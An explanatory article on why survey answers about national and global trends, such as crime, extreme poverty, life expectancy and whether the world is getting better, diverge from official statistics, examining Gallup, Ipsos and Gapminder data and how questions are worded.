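# Why public ratings of national and global trends differ from the official figures: the survey evidence

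## What the surveys ask and what the answers are compared with

For decades pollsters have asked people whether their country, or the world, is getting better or worse. The answers are often gloomier than the statistics on crime, poverty, health or the economy. In October 2025, for example, 73% of US adults told the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank, that they were at least "doing okay" financially, while only about a quarter rated the national economy good or excellent (*Overall Financial Well-Being*).

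Both of these numbers measure opinions, so we need evidence from outside the survey to tell whether people are wrong about the economy. Someone can live comfortably and still think that an economy in which 27% of adults are not doing okay deserves a rating of "only fair".

A study of this subject therefore compares a perceived trend with an official indicator. The perceived trend is what respondents say about how something has changed over a stated or unstated period. The official indicator is a statistical series, usually from a government or an international body, that researchers use as the standard for judging the perceived trend. The perception gap is the difference between the two for the same thing over the same period. Most of the difficulty is in making sure that the survey answers and the indicator cover the same thing and the same period.

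### Declinism and the first polls

The belief that a society or institution is heading downhill is called declinism, and it is far older than polling. The historian Livy lamented the collapsing morals of his fellow Romans more than 2,000 years ago (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023, *The illusion of moral decline*). Edward Gibbon, writing between 1776 and 1788, blamed the fall of Rome on its citizens' loss of civic virtue, and Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* (1918) gave the idea its popular name. The term applies whether or not the belief is true; Rome, for example, did fall.

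In September 1935, during the Great Depression, the American firm Gallup first asked people to name the country's most important problem. They mentioned unemployment, the federal budget, keeping out of war and taxes, according to *Gallup at 90 Years* (2025). Gallup first asked about satisfaction with the country in 1979, according to the same source. Survey questions about moral change go back to at least 1949. Gallup's series on crime in the respondent's own area starts in 1972, according to Political Wire's *Record High 56% Think Local Crime Has Increased* (2022).

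These series follow the public mood, and a question such as the one from 1935 has no right answer. Testing what the public knows requires a standard to compare the answers with. In *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics*, Caplan (2002) compared the general public's answers with economists' answers to the same survey. The two groups disagreed systematically, and Caplan rejected the idea that economists' self-serving bias was the whole reason. Experts can still share a blind spot, which is one argument for using statistics as the standard instead. Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that promotes the use of development data, did so in 2017 with a quiz for the public in fourteen rich countries.

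### Four kinds of question

A **change question** asks respondents to compare two times. Gallup asks whether there is "more crime in the U.S. than there was a year ago, or less" (quoted in *Perception and Reality*, Lopez and Graham's 2026 report for the Council on Criminal Justice). Researchers can compare the answer with the direction in which an indicator moved between the two dates, but not with the size of the change. Mastroianni and Gilbert point out that similar questions on morality show what share of people see a decline but not how steep they think it is. The answer options also matter. On the local version of the crime question, Gallup records "same" only when a respondent volunteers it, as 15% did in October 2023, so when crime has barely changed, the most accurate answer is not among the options offered.

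A **level question** is about the present only, and it yields a trend when pollsters repeat it over the years. For example, pollsters have long asked Americans whether they are satisfied with "the way things are going in this country today". Pew Research Center's *On the Country's 250th Anniversary* (2026) gives the satisfied share as 34% in November 1991 and 29% in January 2026. Researchers can't mark a single reading right or wrong, but they can compare the slope of the whole series with that of an indicator over the same years. The comparison doesn't rely on memory, because respondents in each survey rated the present.

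The pollster has to keep everything else constant, which is hard over 35 years. Pew changed its survey mode, the way it collects answers, from telephone to mainly web between its readings of September 2018 and August 2019. Dissatisfaction rose from 61% to 72% between those readings. The share who did not say whether they were satisfied or dissatisfied fell from 6% to 1%, so some of the increase may come from people who would have told an interviewer that they did not know.

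The same household can also answer questions about change and questions about level differently. The Federal Reserve asks people both how they are managing financially and whether they are better or worse off than 12 months earlier, because someone may be worse off than a year ago and still be doing okay.

A **factual quiz** has a correct answer because its writers fix the quantity, the place and the period in advance. Gapminder's *In the last 20 years, the proportion of the world's population* covers a quiz question on whether the share of people in extreme poverty has almost halved, stayed roughly the same or almost doubled. Gapminder scores the answers against World Bank figures, in which the share fell from 29.5% in 1997 to 9.1% in 2017. That is a fall of more than two-thirds, so even the correct option, "almost halved", understates the change. On average, 9% of respondents chose that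 option.

A **broad rating** covers the state of a country or the world as a whole. The polling firm YouGov asked, "All things considered, do you think the world is getting better or worse?" In France and Australia only 3% said better, as Our World in Data's *Optimism and Pessimism* (2018) reports. Broad ratings can be worded as change questions, like YouGov's, or as level questions, like Pew's satisfaction item. Another common version is about direction. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, that the country was heading in the wrong direction, and 26% said the right one.

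A broad rating cannot be checked against any single series. Calling one mistaken requires first deciding which indicators count and how much weight each deserves. One person may be thinking of falling child mortality and another of rising carbon dioxide emissions, so they can rate the world differently while agreeing on every fact. Some broad ratings cannot be checked yet because they are partly forecasts. In December 2025, for example, 59% of Americans told Pew Research Center that the country's best years were behind it.

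### When an answer counts as mistaken

A researcher who calls a survey answer mistaken has to show that the answer and the official indicator cover the same quantity, place and period, and that the indicator is sound. Published comparisons often meet only some of these conditions.

Gallup does not define "crime", and Asher (2026) points out in *Americans' Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality* that one respondent may be thinking of car break-ins and another of murder. If murders rise in a year when thefts fall, "more" and "less" are both defensible answers. "More crime" also literally means a larger number of crimes, whereas most published comparisons use crimes per head. If the population grows by 1% while the rate falls by 0.5%, the number of crimes rises slightly. The difference between the count and the rate is small from one year to the next, so it could hardly explain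 why a large majority gives the wrong answer during a steep fall, but it can matter when the trend is nearly flat.

Survey answers about people's own area can be checked only against local figures, not national ones. In October 2022, 56% of Americans told Gallup that crime in their area had risen over the past year. If crime fell steeply in a few large cities and rose slightly everywhere else, the national total could drop while most people truthfully reported more crime where they lived.

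The following example uses invented burglary rates for a town to illustrate the period. A pollster surveys the town at the end of year 5.

| Year | Burglaries per 1,000 households |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 24 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 4 | 32 |
| 5 | 29 |

The town's burglary rate has fallen from 32 to 29 in the past year, or by about 9%, but it is 45% higher than four years ago, when it was 20. Suppose that 60% of residents say burglary is worse than a year ago and worse than four years ago, while the other 40% say it is better on both questions. The majority is wrong about the past year and right about the past four, although the same belief about the town is behind both answers. Many of them may be giving their impression of recent years whatever date the pollster mentions. That is a milder error than believing that burglaries have jumped since last year, but a pollster who asks only the one-year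 question cannot tell which error they are making.

A question that gives no date for comparison has no correct answer. Mastroianni and Gilbert found such questions in polling archives, including one on whether people are more or less friendly to their neighbours than in "the past". They also found that respondents pay some attention to dates, since Americans were more likely to report moral decline when the question covered a longer period, such as a decade instead of a year. However, the length of the period accounted for only about a tenth of the variation between questions.

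The official figures can also cover a different period from the one the survey asks about. Gallup's latest crime poll went out in November 2026, when the newest full-year figures were for 2025. People were comparing late 2026 with late 2025, while the available statistics compared 2025 with 2024. Asher sees every sign that crime has continued to fall in 2026, so the mismatch matters little this time. In a year when the trend reversed, it could make correct answers look wrong.

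The official indicator can also be flawed. Police figures omit unreported crimes, and Lopez and Graham put the reporting rate for most violent crimes other than homicide below 70%. They raise the possibility that people become more likely to call the police as they worry more about crime. Recorded crime would then rise because of the perception it is supposed to check.

A victimisation survey avoids this by asking people whether they were victims of crime, so it also counts unreported crimes. But it depends on people agreeing to take part, and *The Evolution and Interpretation of "Statistical Purposes"* (2026) describes a "precipitous decline" in response rates to US federal surveys over the past two decades. Low response makes a figure wrong only if the people who refuse differ from those who answer, which is hard to check. In Gallup's *Exploring the Local Positivity Bias in Crime Perceptions*,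 the firm's senior scientist Frank Newport adds that the various crime statistics sometimes contradict one another. The figures are safest to rely on when separate series agree, as they did in 2025, when both police-recorded and unreported crime fell.

### Errors that cancel and errors that do not

People's guesses can contain random error, which falls on both sides of the true figure, and systematic error, which goes in one direction. If half the residents of the invented town guess 24 burglaries per 1,000 households and the other half guess 34, nobody is right, but the average is the correct figure, 29. If everyone guesses 34, the average is 34, and interviewing another 10,000 people will not improve it.

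A largely uninformed public can still be right on average if people's errors cancel out. Caplan (2008), in *Majorities Against Utility*, calls this the "Miracle of Aggregation" and argues that the evidence is against it because voters' errors tend to lean the same way.

Multiple-choice questions allow a direct test of whether people are only guessing, because random guessing produces predictable scores. Gapminder's quiz had 12 questions with three options each, so a person choosing at random would average 4 correct answers. The public averaged 2.2. A random guesser has a (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%, chance of getting all 12 wrong, but 15% of respondents did. Only 10% beat the random average, compared with roughly 37% of pure guessers. Ignorance alone cannot produce scores this low, so something led people to choose particular wrong answers.

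Gapminder's choice of questions contributed to the low average score. It dropped a thirteenth question, on climate forecasts, because 87% of respondents got it right. Including it would raise the average to about 3.1 out of 13, still below the 4.3 expected from guessing.

The test is cruder with two options but still useful. In all but three of the 32 readings that Gallup took from 1989 to 2025, a majority said that crime was rising nationally. If respondents had answered by tossing a coin, a majority would have said so in about half the readings. Asher reports a fourth exception in the November 2026 poll, when 46% said that crime had risen.

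Errors can be systematic without being pessimistic. People consistently overestimate the size of minority groups, and psychologists disagree about why. One group of researchers argues that when people answer without knowing the true figure, they shift their estimate towards the size they expect groups in general to have, which makes their estimates for small groups too high. Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, reply that this is only a partial explanation, because people from small groups also stand out in perception and memory before anyone is surveyed.

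### Three families of explanation

The disagreement over minority groups is about whether people hold false beliefs or the survey produces the error, and the same dispute runs through the research on perceived trends. A perception gap has three kinds of explanation. People may be wrong about the thing the indicator measures. The indicator may not measure what they care about, so that their answer is a fair report on something the statisticians did not count. Or the survey may distort the answer through its wording, its options or the way respondents choose to use it.

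A single gap can have causes from more than one family, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes. Paul Dolan, a behavioural scientist at the London School of Economics, combines two families in his explanation, as summarised by Our World in Data. People seldom think about the state of the nation, so they make up an answer on the spot and give recent events too much weight. The question may also suggest to them that something is wrong: "who would bother to ask if everything were okay?" Newport suggests that some respondents who tell Gallup that national crime is up may be expressing unhappiness about crime, whether or not they think it rose in the last year.

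## Quizzes on global and national facts

Most of the answers behind Gapminder's 2017 quiz came from one online survey by the polling company Ipsos, which questioned 10,024 adults, none over 64, in twelve of the fourteen countries between 25 July and 6 August 2017. Ipsos' *Mind the Gap* (2017) gives the results by country. Another firm, Novus, covered Norway and Finland.

Ipsos asked people how "the proportion of people living in extreme poverty, worldwide" had changed in the last 20 years. Across the twelve countries, 61% answered that it had almost doubled, 32% that it had remained more or less the same, and 7%, correctly, that it had almost halved. Swedes did best, with 25% right, followed by the Japanese with 10%. Only 5% got it right in the United States and 2% in Hungary, where 81% chose "almost doubled". Ipsos interviewed only about 500 people in some countries, including Sweden and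 Hungary, which gives a margin of error of 4.5 points. Sweden's lead is real, but the order of the lowest-scoring countries means little. Norwegians matched the Swedes at 25%, according to Gapminder's *In the last 20 years, the proportion of the world’s population living*.

### What a score below one third can prove

The public's average score on the whole quiz was well below the one third expected from blind guessing. Gapminder illustrates this benchmark with chimpanzees picking bananas marked A, B and C. The share of people who answer a single question correctly can also be compared with one third.

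Suppose every respondent either knows the answer, picks blindly, or holds a belief that leads to a wrong option. On average, one in three blind pickers is right. If only 7% of all answers are right, at most 21% of the sample picked blindly, even if nobody knew the answer. The other 79% or more had some reason to prefer a wrong option. Luck in the sampling cannot explain the low score, because with 10,024 blind pickers the share of right answers would almost always fall within a point of 33%. The same calculation proves much less for Sweden, where up to 75% of respondents could have picked blindly.

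The calculation assumes that people who don't know the answer choose evenly among the options, but many of them probably don't, because the middle option feels safe. If nobody in a country knew the answer, half the people chose the middle option, and the rest split evenly between the two ends, only 25% would be right on a question whose correct answer is at one end, even though nobody held a false belief.

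Most of Gapminder's questions are open to this problem. Eleven of the twelve have options that run in order, and in nine of those the correct answer is at one end. In the other two, on where most people live and why the world's population will grow, it is in the middle. Comparing the two ends with each other is a fairer test, because people who don't know the answer and choose cautiously will favour the middle but pick each end equally often. Eight of the nine questions with the answer at one end have an obviously gloomy end and a hopeful one, and the exception is about the number of children in 2100. The table gives the share of respondents in the Ipsos survey who chose each option.

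| Question | Gloomy end | Middle | Hopeful end (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World share in extreme poverty, last 20 years | 61% (almost doubled) | 32% (same) | 7% (almost halved) |
| Girls in low-income countries who finish primary school | 60% (20% of girls) | 33% (40%) | 7% (60%) |
| Yearly deaths from natural disasters, last 100 years | 48% (more than doubled) | 43% (same) | 9% (less than half) |
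| Tigers, giant pandas and black rhinos: how many are more endangered than in 1996 | 64% (two) | 27% (one) | 9% (none) |
| One-year-olds with some vaccination | 42% (20% of children) | 45% (50%) | 13% (80%) |
| Years of school for women of 30, when men have 10 | 26% (3 years) | 52% (6) | 22% (9) |
| People with some access to electricity | 21% (20% of people) | 58% (50%) | 21% (80%) |
| World life expectancy | 17% (50 years) | 44% (60) | 38% (70) |

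On the poverty question, almost nine times as many people chose the most pessimistic answer as the most optimistic one, which is very unlikely to result from ignorance alone. On electricity, equal shares chose the most pessimistic and most optimistic answers. The public scored below chance on that question only because 58% chose the middle answer, and we can't tell from the answers whether those people believed that half the world lacks electricity or had no idea. On life expectancy, people did better than chance. The low average score therefore combines strong false beliefs about some subjects with what may be plain ignorance about others.

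Gapminder's questions also had no "don't know" option. People who had never thought about world poverty had to choose an answer, and a hunch formed on the spot counted the same as a firm belief. Offering "don't know" solves this but lowers the score expected from random guessing. If 15% of people choose that option and everyone else guesses, 28% of the sample will be right, not 33%. People who admit that they don't know also hold no false belief, so right and wrong answers should be compared only among people who gave an answer.

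### The same question in 28 countries

In the same summer Ipsos ran a larger survey with the Gates Foundation, a large funder of global health and development work. Ipsos' *Perils of Perception* (2017) reports 26,489 interviews in 28 countries between 21 July and 25 August. The survey asked eight questions about progress in poor countries, and the average respondent got two right.

Our World in Data's *Most of us are wrong about how the world has changed* (2018) reports on a survey that asked whether the proportion of the world's population in extreme poverty had "decreased, increased, or remained the same" over 20 years. 52% said it had increased, and about one in five correctly said it had decreased. The share who answered correctly was 15% in developed countries and 24% in developing countries.

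That 15% is about twice the 7% from the twelve-country survey, and the different answer options are a likely reason. To choose "almost halved" in the Gapminder version, respondents had to know both the direction and the size of the change. Someone who believed that poverty had fallen by a tenth would have had to answer "more or less the same" in that version, but would have been right in the other. The surveys also covered different sets of countries, so wording may not account for all of the difference. Even in the easier version, far more people got the direction wrong than right.

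Respondents did better on child mortality. On average, 39% correctly said that it had fallen in developing regions over 20 years, which is a little above chance.

People in poorer countries knew more about both trends. Ipsos suggests this is because people recognize progress they have lived through. But Ipsos used online panels in 25 countries and interviewed people in person only in Nigeria, Kenya and Senegal. Online panels in poor countries tend to reach better-educated residents, so some of the difference in knowledge may come from who answered and how they were surveyed.

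The survey also found that the best-informed people were the most hopeful. About one in eight respondents got five or more questions right, and they expected more improvement for themselves and for the world. Among those who got none right, only 17% expected the world to be better off in future. Max Roser, who wrote the Our World in Data article, warns that this is a correlation and that he knows of no study of whether correcting people's beliefs changes their expectations. The eight questions were also about progress, so optimistic people who don't know the answers but always guess "better" will score well. Some of the link between knowledge and hope may therefore come from optimistic guessing.

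### Murder rates at home

Ipsos' Perils of Perception series compares public beliefs with statistics. Its best-known edition, *Perils of Perception* (2017), covered 38 countries and asked people about their own country, which they might be expected to know more about than vaccination in distant ones. It includes a chart for 30 of the countries on whether the murder rate was "higher, lower, or about the same as it was in 2000". Unlike the yearly crime polls, this question fixed a starting year well in the past.

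On average, 46% said the figure was higher, 30% said it was about the same, 7% said it was lower and 15% did not know. According to Ipsos, the actual figure fell by 29% across these countries.

Answers differed widely between countries. In South Africa 85% thought that the rate was higher, although it had fallen by 29%. In Mexico 76% correctly thought that it was higher, as it had risen by 57%, and the 62% of Peruvians who said "higher" were also right. In China, where the rate had fallen by 65%, only 23% thought that it had risen. The rate had not changed in Brazil or Sweden, and 12% of Brazilians and 36% of Swedes correctly answered "about the same".

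"About the same" has no fixed meaning, which complicates the scoring. The American murder rate was 11% lower than in 2000, and the rates in France, Belgium and Denmark had fallen by similar amounts. Someone who called such a fall over about 15 years "about the same" gave a reasonable answer. In eight of the 30 countries, the rate changed by 11% or less.

The well-known finding that only 7% of people thought murder had fallen may be the result of a labelling error. When the same Ipsos survey asked about deaths from terrorism, "don't know" answers were common in Japan (25%) and Poland (21%) and rare in India, Indonesia and Sweden (7% each). The murder chart has a column with a similar pattern (Japan 18%, Poland 16%, India 6%, Indonesia 5%, Sweden 4%), but Ipsos labels it "lower". The column labelled "don't know" is highest in China (32%) and Singapore (28%), where murder had fallen most steeply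 or nearly so, and lowest in Mexico and Brazil (3% each), as one would expect if it showed the "lower" answers. If Ipsos swapped the two labels, 15% of people thought that murder had fallen. That would still be well below chance, and three times as many people said "higher", so the main finding would hold, though about twice as many people would have answered correctly as reported.

The correct answer to a quiz question can depend on the years chosen, as the terrorism question shows. Ipsos asked whether terrorist attacks in the respondent's country had caused more deaths in 2002–2016 than in 1985–2000. On average 34% said more, 33% about the same and 19% fewer. In the United States deaths fell from 236 to 190, so "fewer" was right, and 22% of Americans chose it. Neither period includes 2001, when the attacks of 11 September killed almost 3,000 people. If the later period had started one year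 earlier, the correct American answer would have been "more". Ipsos stated the dates in full, so the question was fair, but a respondent who thought loosely of "before and after September 11th" could easily get it wrong. In France deaths rose from 123 to 270, and 65% correctly answered "more".

### The newest editions

Ipsos' *Perils of Perception* (2024) repeated the murder question, with "homicide" in place of "murder", among 22,989 adults in 30 countries in September and October 2024. Of these, 59% said the rate was higher than in 2000, 25% about the same and 16% lower. Between 2017 and 2024, the share who said "higher" rose from 44% to 68% in France, from 36% to 53% in Great Britain and from 52% to 56% in the United States. In South Africa it fell from 85% to 74%. The 2024 results show no "don't know" answers, so part of the rise may come from people who would have chosen that option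 in 2017. The list of countries also changed, which makes the two averages hard to compare.

Ipsos reports that majorities in 25 of the 30 countries thought the murder rate had risen, while it was about the same or lower everywhere except Mexico. The claim about actual rates may not hold for every country. Ipsos' own 2017 chart puts Peru's murder rate 44% above its 2000 level. The 2024 charts that plot beliefs against actual change name only 24 countries. Peru, Chile and Türkiye are not among them, although they are three of the four countries where the largest shares of people said that homicide had risen.

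Ipsos also asked people why the public gets such things wrong. The most common answer was social media, given by 45%. Only 16% said that the figures, rather than people's views, are often wrong, and this share ranged from 6% in Japan to 26% in India.

Gapminder's *Global Misconception Study 2019* (2019) put eighteen questions to 15,500 people in 31 countries. *The Sustainable Development Misconceptions Study 2020* (2020), also by Gapminder, put eighteen questions on the United Nations' development goals to 1,036 people in four Nordic countries and 150 in the United Kingdom. Respondents in the 2020 study averaged 3.2 correct answers, compared with 6 expected from random guessing. One in twenty got every question wrong, compared with fewer than one in a thousand expected from guessing, and 7% got more than 6 right, compared with about 39% expected.

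Sixteen of those eighteen questions have ordered options, and in all sixteen the correct answer is at one end, so a respondent who always chose the middle would have scored zero on them. But caution alone could explain an average of 3.2 only if about two-thirds of all answers were in the middle, a larger share than on any question in the table above.

The most recent study listed in Gapminder's *Misconception Studies*, from June 2023, is about refugees. Living Geography's *Refugee Misconception Study* (2023) reports that people in seven countries answered an average of 2.1 out of nine questions correctly, while guessing would give 3. Those who wanted more refugees in their country and those who wanted fewer were about equally wrong.

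In a later version of the poverty question, 12% of respondents chose the correct answer, "more than halved", according to Gapminder's *Survey Results*. In Colombia and Jordan 5% did, no better than in France and Spain, so people outside rich countries do not always answer more accurately.

Gapminder also used a different design, asking people in the United Kingdom, Japan and Brazil about the progress of each of the world's 197 countries. From some 60,000 responses, it concluded that most people are roughly correct about the West, and that the countries whose progress they severely underestimate are elsewhere.

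### Did the questioners choose what people would fail?

Gapminder looks for misconceptions, and promises to "continue hunting them down", rather than sampling its questions at random from all the facts about the world. The average score on these questions is therefore weak evidence of how much the public knows in general.

Some evidence from 2017 counts against the idea that Gapminder deliberately picked questions people would get wrong. The Ipsos survey included two fact questions that are not in Gapminder's published quiz, on women's share of parliamentary seats and on adult literacy. Respectively, 20% and 15% of the public answered them correctly, so leaving them out did not make people look worse. Dropping the easy climate question did lower the average score, but it did not change the results for individual questions, such as the finding that 61% of people think extreme poverty has almost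 doubled.

A more serious criticism is that the choice of trends favours improvement. Gapminder's quiz opens *Factfulness* (2018), a bestseller by the Swedish health professor Hans Rosling with his son Ola Rosling and daughter-in-law Anna Rosling Rönnlund. In *The One-Sided Worldview of Hans Rosling* (Quillette, 2018), the Swedish academic Christian Berggren objects that the book has many graphs of bad things in decline and good things on the rise, but none of bad things on the rise. It charts the fall in oil spills but not plastic in the oceans, and the fall in hunger but not the spread of obesity. It also has no graph of air pollution in industrialising Asia, although dirty air killed an estimated 1.1 million people in India in 2017, 50% more than in 1990. Berggren accepts the book's account of health, schooling and income, but argues that its evidence is selective even though it claims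 to show "how it really is".

Gapminder's quiz has the same tilt. Frank Götmark, a Swedish scientist who writes for a group concerned with population growth, counts eleven of the thirteen questions as about people and two as about the environment. He calls the question on tigers, pandas and rhinos deceptive, because these three get special protection while thousands of other species are under threat. The only worsening trend in the quiz was the rise in global temperature, and Gapminder left that question out of the score.

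Götmark and his colleagues then wrote rival questions, in The Overpopulation Project's *Can the book “Factfulness” be improved?*. By how much did populations of wild vertebrates decline between 1970 and 2012? (58%, from options of 18%, 38% and 58%.) What share of the coral reefs that scientists surveyed has bleached severely since 1980? (94%.) What happened to the yearly loss of tropical tree cover between 2003 and 2017? (It grew about two and a half times.)

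These trends are real and important, but the questions share the weaknesses of Gapminder's. The worst option is correct in all five, so a pessimist who knew nothing would get full marks. The tree-cover question ends in 2017, which the critics' own source describes as the second-worst year on record. Dag Lindgren, a reader of the article, added a warning about the vertebrate figure. He says that counts of Swedish birds at sites volunteers choose themselves show a decline much like the global one, whereas counts since 2000 at a systematic sample of sites show none.

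Ola Rosling replied underneath the article. He welcomed the questions and said that Gapminder would start testing them on small samples. He also pointed out that many people do not know what a vertebrate is, and that the highest option for overfished stocks was 34%, so anyone who believed the figure to be higher could not show it. He therefore wanted to try the questions with open answers as well. The limit set by the highest option also affects Gapminder's own questions. A person who thinks that 95% of the world has electricity would choose 80% and count as right.

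Some of the 2020 questions partly address the criticism, because the public's mistakes on them make the world look better than it is. A majority thought that fossil fuels provide much less of the world's energy than the actual 81%, and people also underestimated how much of the excess heat from global warming goes into the oceans. On another question, people overestimated the share of species assessed by biologists that are under threat, which is about 30%. But these questions are about levels. Only two of the eighteen are about change over time, on suicide and on the population of low-income countries, and both changes are improvements. Gapminder's published scores still don't show whether the public is as wrong about trends that are getting worse.

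Others defend the emphasis on progress. Quillette's *The One-Sided Worldview of Eco-Pessimists* (2018), by writers with no link to Gapminder, responds to Berggren by attacking what it sees as the pull of environmental narratives. The Conversation's *Survey shows gloomy public wrong about crime, immigrants and teen pregnancies* argues that despair is a bigger danger than complacency because people who think all is lost will not act. Götmark expects the reverse, and points to how reports of famine move millions to give. These claims about the effects of good news don't address whether the questions were a fair sample.

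### Does the poverty answer depend on the line?

Of these questions, the one on poverty has attracted the most attention. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than a fixed amount a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. In Gapminder's *Fact Question 3* the line is $1.90, and the share of people below it fell from 34% in 1993 to 10.7% in 2013. Gapminder concedes that these figures are very uncertain, since the poorest people are mostly subsistence farmers or slum dwellers with few recorded transactions. It argues that the sources of error are probably constant over time, so they affect the estimated level of poverty but not the direction of the trend. The errors may not be constant, but they would have to change enormously to turn a fall of two-thirds into a rise.

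In June 2025 the World Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, based on newer price data, and its estimate for 2022 rose from 9.0% to 10.5% of the world's population. The higher line also counts more people as poor in earlier years, so comparing an old figure with a new one could make poverty seem to have jumped. The share in 1997 was 29.5% on the older line, so it is probably at least that on the new one. Falling from 29.5% to 10.5% is a 64% drop, so "almost halved" is still the best of Gapminder's three options for the long-run trend.

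Roser states that the share of people below any poverty line has fallen in recent decades. The world's population grew by roughly 27% between 1997 and 2017, so the share had to fall by more than about 21% for the number of poor people to fall as well. At the lowest lines it fell by far more, and the number dropped from about 1.7 billion (29.5% of 5.9 billion people) to about 0.7 billion (9.1% of 7.5 billion). At a much higher line, the share could fall while the number rose. The question asks about the proportion, but in that case a respondent who was thinking of numbers could have some reason to answer "increased".

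The starting year affects the correct answer more than the choice of poverty line does. The share of people below the line fell by about 15%, from 10.7% in 2013 to 9.1% in 2017. Over those four years the correct answer would be "remained more or less the same", and someone who followed the news closely then could have formed that impression. Both surveys specified 20 years, and over that period "increased" is wrong.

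Respondents may also have had a different kind of poverty in mind, since the surveys did not define "extreme". In 2020, Gapminder asked what share of people in countries like Germany and the United States live on less than $2 a day. The answer was under 1%, but most people chose 11% or 21%. Gapminder guesses that people see poverty at home that seems indefensible and assume it must be the worst kind. If so, some of those who said that extreme poverty was rising were thinking of homeless people in their own cities. Relative poverty, which counts people as poor when they fall far behind the typical income in their own country, can rise even when poverty measured by any fixed line is falling.

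## Ratings of the world and the country set against ratings of one's own life

In 2015 YouGov asked more than 18,000 people in 17 countries whether the world is getting better or worse. Unlike a quiz question about extreme poverty, this question has no correct answer. On average, 10% said "better". In France 81% said "worse", as did 65% in both Britain and the United States. Chinese internet users were the most hopeful, with 41% saying "better", followed by Indonesians with 23%.

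YouGov contrasts these answers with two centuries of improvement in life expectancy, poverty and the risk of murder. But the question didn't specify a period, and few people would think back to 1815 when answering it. For someone thinking of the previous five years, which included the war in Syria, "worse" was a reasonable answer.

Later surveys gave similar results. In 2017, Ipsos' British arm asked people whether the world was getting better, getting worse or neither, and 13% chose "better", according to Murray (2017). China again had the highest share, at 53%, compared with 43% in India and 16% in the United States. WTOP's *Most Think the World Has Gotten Worse in the Last Year* describes a survey from the end of 2016 that asked specifically about the past year. About 60% of more than 21,000 people in 36 countries said the world had become worse.

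Turkey was the most pessimistic country in that survey, with more than 80% saying "worse" a few months after an attempted military coup. Many Turks were probably judging the world by what had just happened in Turkey. UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, found that people with money troubles were less likely to think the world was becoming a better place, and that older people were less hopeful than the young in all but three of the countries it surveyed. Ratings of the world therefore partly reflect respondents' own country, finances and age.

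### Born in 1975 or in 2025

For *Is Life Getting Better?* (2025), Ipsos asked 23,772 adults under 75 in 30 countries between 22 August and 5 September 2025 whether they would choose "being born 50 years ago, or being born today". 44% chose 1975, 24% chose 2025 and 32% expressed no preference.

Baby Boomers (born 1945 to 1965) preferred 1975 over 2025 by 54% to 11%, and Generation X (born 1966 to 1979) did so by 55% to 15%. Millennials also preferred 1975, but by a smaller margin, 39% to 28%. Generation Z (born 1996 to 2012) preferred 2025 by 38% to 34%.

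Asking people whether they would rather be born in 1975 or 2025 asks for a preference, so no answer can be factually wrong. A person born in 1975 is now 50, while a child born in 2025 will live mostly in decades still to come. Someone who thinks life is better today than in 1975 could therefore still choose 1975 out of fear of the future. Members of Generation X who choose 1975 are also choosing something close to the life they have already had, which may explain part of the difference between generations.

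Ipsos then asked people to compare seven aspects of life in their country today with 1975. Those who saw no difference or did not know make up the rest of each row.

| Aspect of life | Better in 1975 | Better today |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the environment | 61% | 18% |
| Feeling safe on the streets | 55% | 20% |
| How happy people are | 55% | 16% |
| Living without fear of war or conflict | 40% | 23% |
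| People's living standards | 38% | 38% |
| Quality of the education system | 35% | 40% |
| Quality of healthcare | 24% | 52% |

People did not prefer the past on everything. About 72% of the population of these countries were born after 1975, so most of the answers cannot come from memory, though memory may affect the views of older people.

The answers on healthcare fit the statistics best. Ipsos lists life expectancy for each country in both years, and it rose in all 30, by almost 22 years in India and 13.5 in Mexico. Hungary and India were the only countries where more people said healthcare was better in 1975 than said it is better now. The Hungarians may be right, because life expectancy also depends on diet, smoking and clean water, and a health service can get harder to use while people live longer. The Indian answer is harder to defend, because life expectancy there was 50.8 years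 in 1975.

Ipsos also asked people to guess their country's life expectancy in 1975 and today. The average Mexican guess fell by about three years, from 71.8 to 68.5, while the true figure rose from 61.9 to 75.4. In nine of the 30 countries, the average guesses implied a fall that never happened. In 20 others they implied a smaller rise than the real one, and only the Japanese overestimated the improvement. A few careless answers can distort an average, and the Thai guess of 46.8 years for today suggests that some people misread the question. Still, twice as many Mexicans said healthcare was better today as said it was better in 1975, so people can notice better healthcare without knowing that life expectancy has risen.

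The public's view that the environment was better in 1975 is defensible. The planet is warmer now, and wild vertebrate populations shrank by more than half between 1970 and 2012, by the estimate Götmark and his colleagues used. The opposite view is also defensible for a respondent thinking of the air in a rich country's cities, since cars no longer burn leaded petrol. But the differences between countries do not follow local air quality. In Britain 57% said the environment was better in 1975, compared with 44% in India, where deaths from dirty air have risen.

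Respondents in the gloomiest countries are most clearly wrong about living standards, at least if the term means what people can buy. In France, 59% said living standards were higher in 1975 and 21% said they are higher today, although inflation-adjusted output per person is far higher now. Ipsos points out that in Britain, where 52% would rather have been born in 1975, inflation that year was 24%. French respondents who were thinking of secure jobs or cheap housing would have a better case. Answers about feeling safe on the streets are even harder to check, because crime rates do not measure how safe people feel.

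South Korea is the only country where more people chose 2025 over 1975, by 44% to 19%. Among South Koreans, 80% said living standards were better today and 85% said the same of healthcare. They also guessed their life expectancy to within a year for both dates. Hwanglye Park, who runs Ipsos in South Korea, attributes this to growth so fast that parents lived in poverty and their children in an era of smartphones. Poland and Singapore, which have also grown quickly, narrowly preferred 1975, by 32% to 31% and 34% to 30% respectively.

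The period covered matters, as it did with the invented burglary figures. A few weeks later, in a separate Ipsos survey, 85% of South Koreans said that 2025, the year a court removed their president from office, had been a bad year for their country.

### One's own life as a yardstick

Researchers can also check people's ratings of the country or the world without official figures, by asking the same people about their own lives. People know their own situation better than any statistician does, and for some purposes their answers can be added up to describe the country. If 73 out of 100 people say they are managing, but most of the 100 believe that the majority are struggling, that belief is wrong.

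The clearest comparison asks people to guess how others will answer, so that their guesses can be checked against the actual answers. In *Many people are individually optimistic but think the world is falling apart*, Ritchie describes surveys that asked people whether they were happy and what share of their compatriots would say they were. People guessed too low in every country. South Koreans guessed that 25% of their fellow citizens would call themselves happy, but 90% did.

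Blind guesses between 0 and 100 would average 50, so ignorance alone cannot explain the South Koreans' average guess of 25%, just as it could not explain the lowest quiz scores. Either they had some reason to think that most people around them were unhappy, or they suspected that many people who say they are happy are not.

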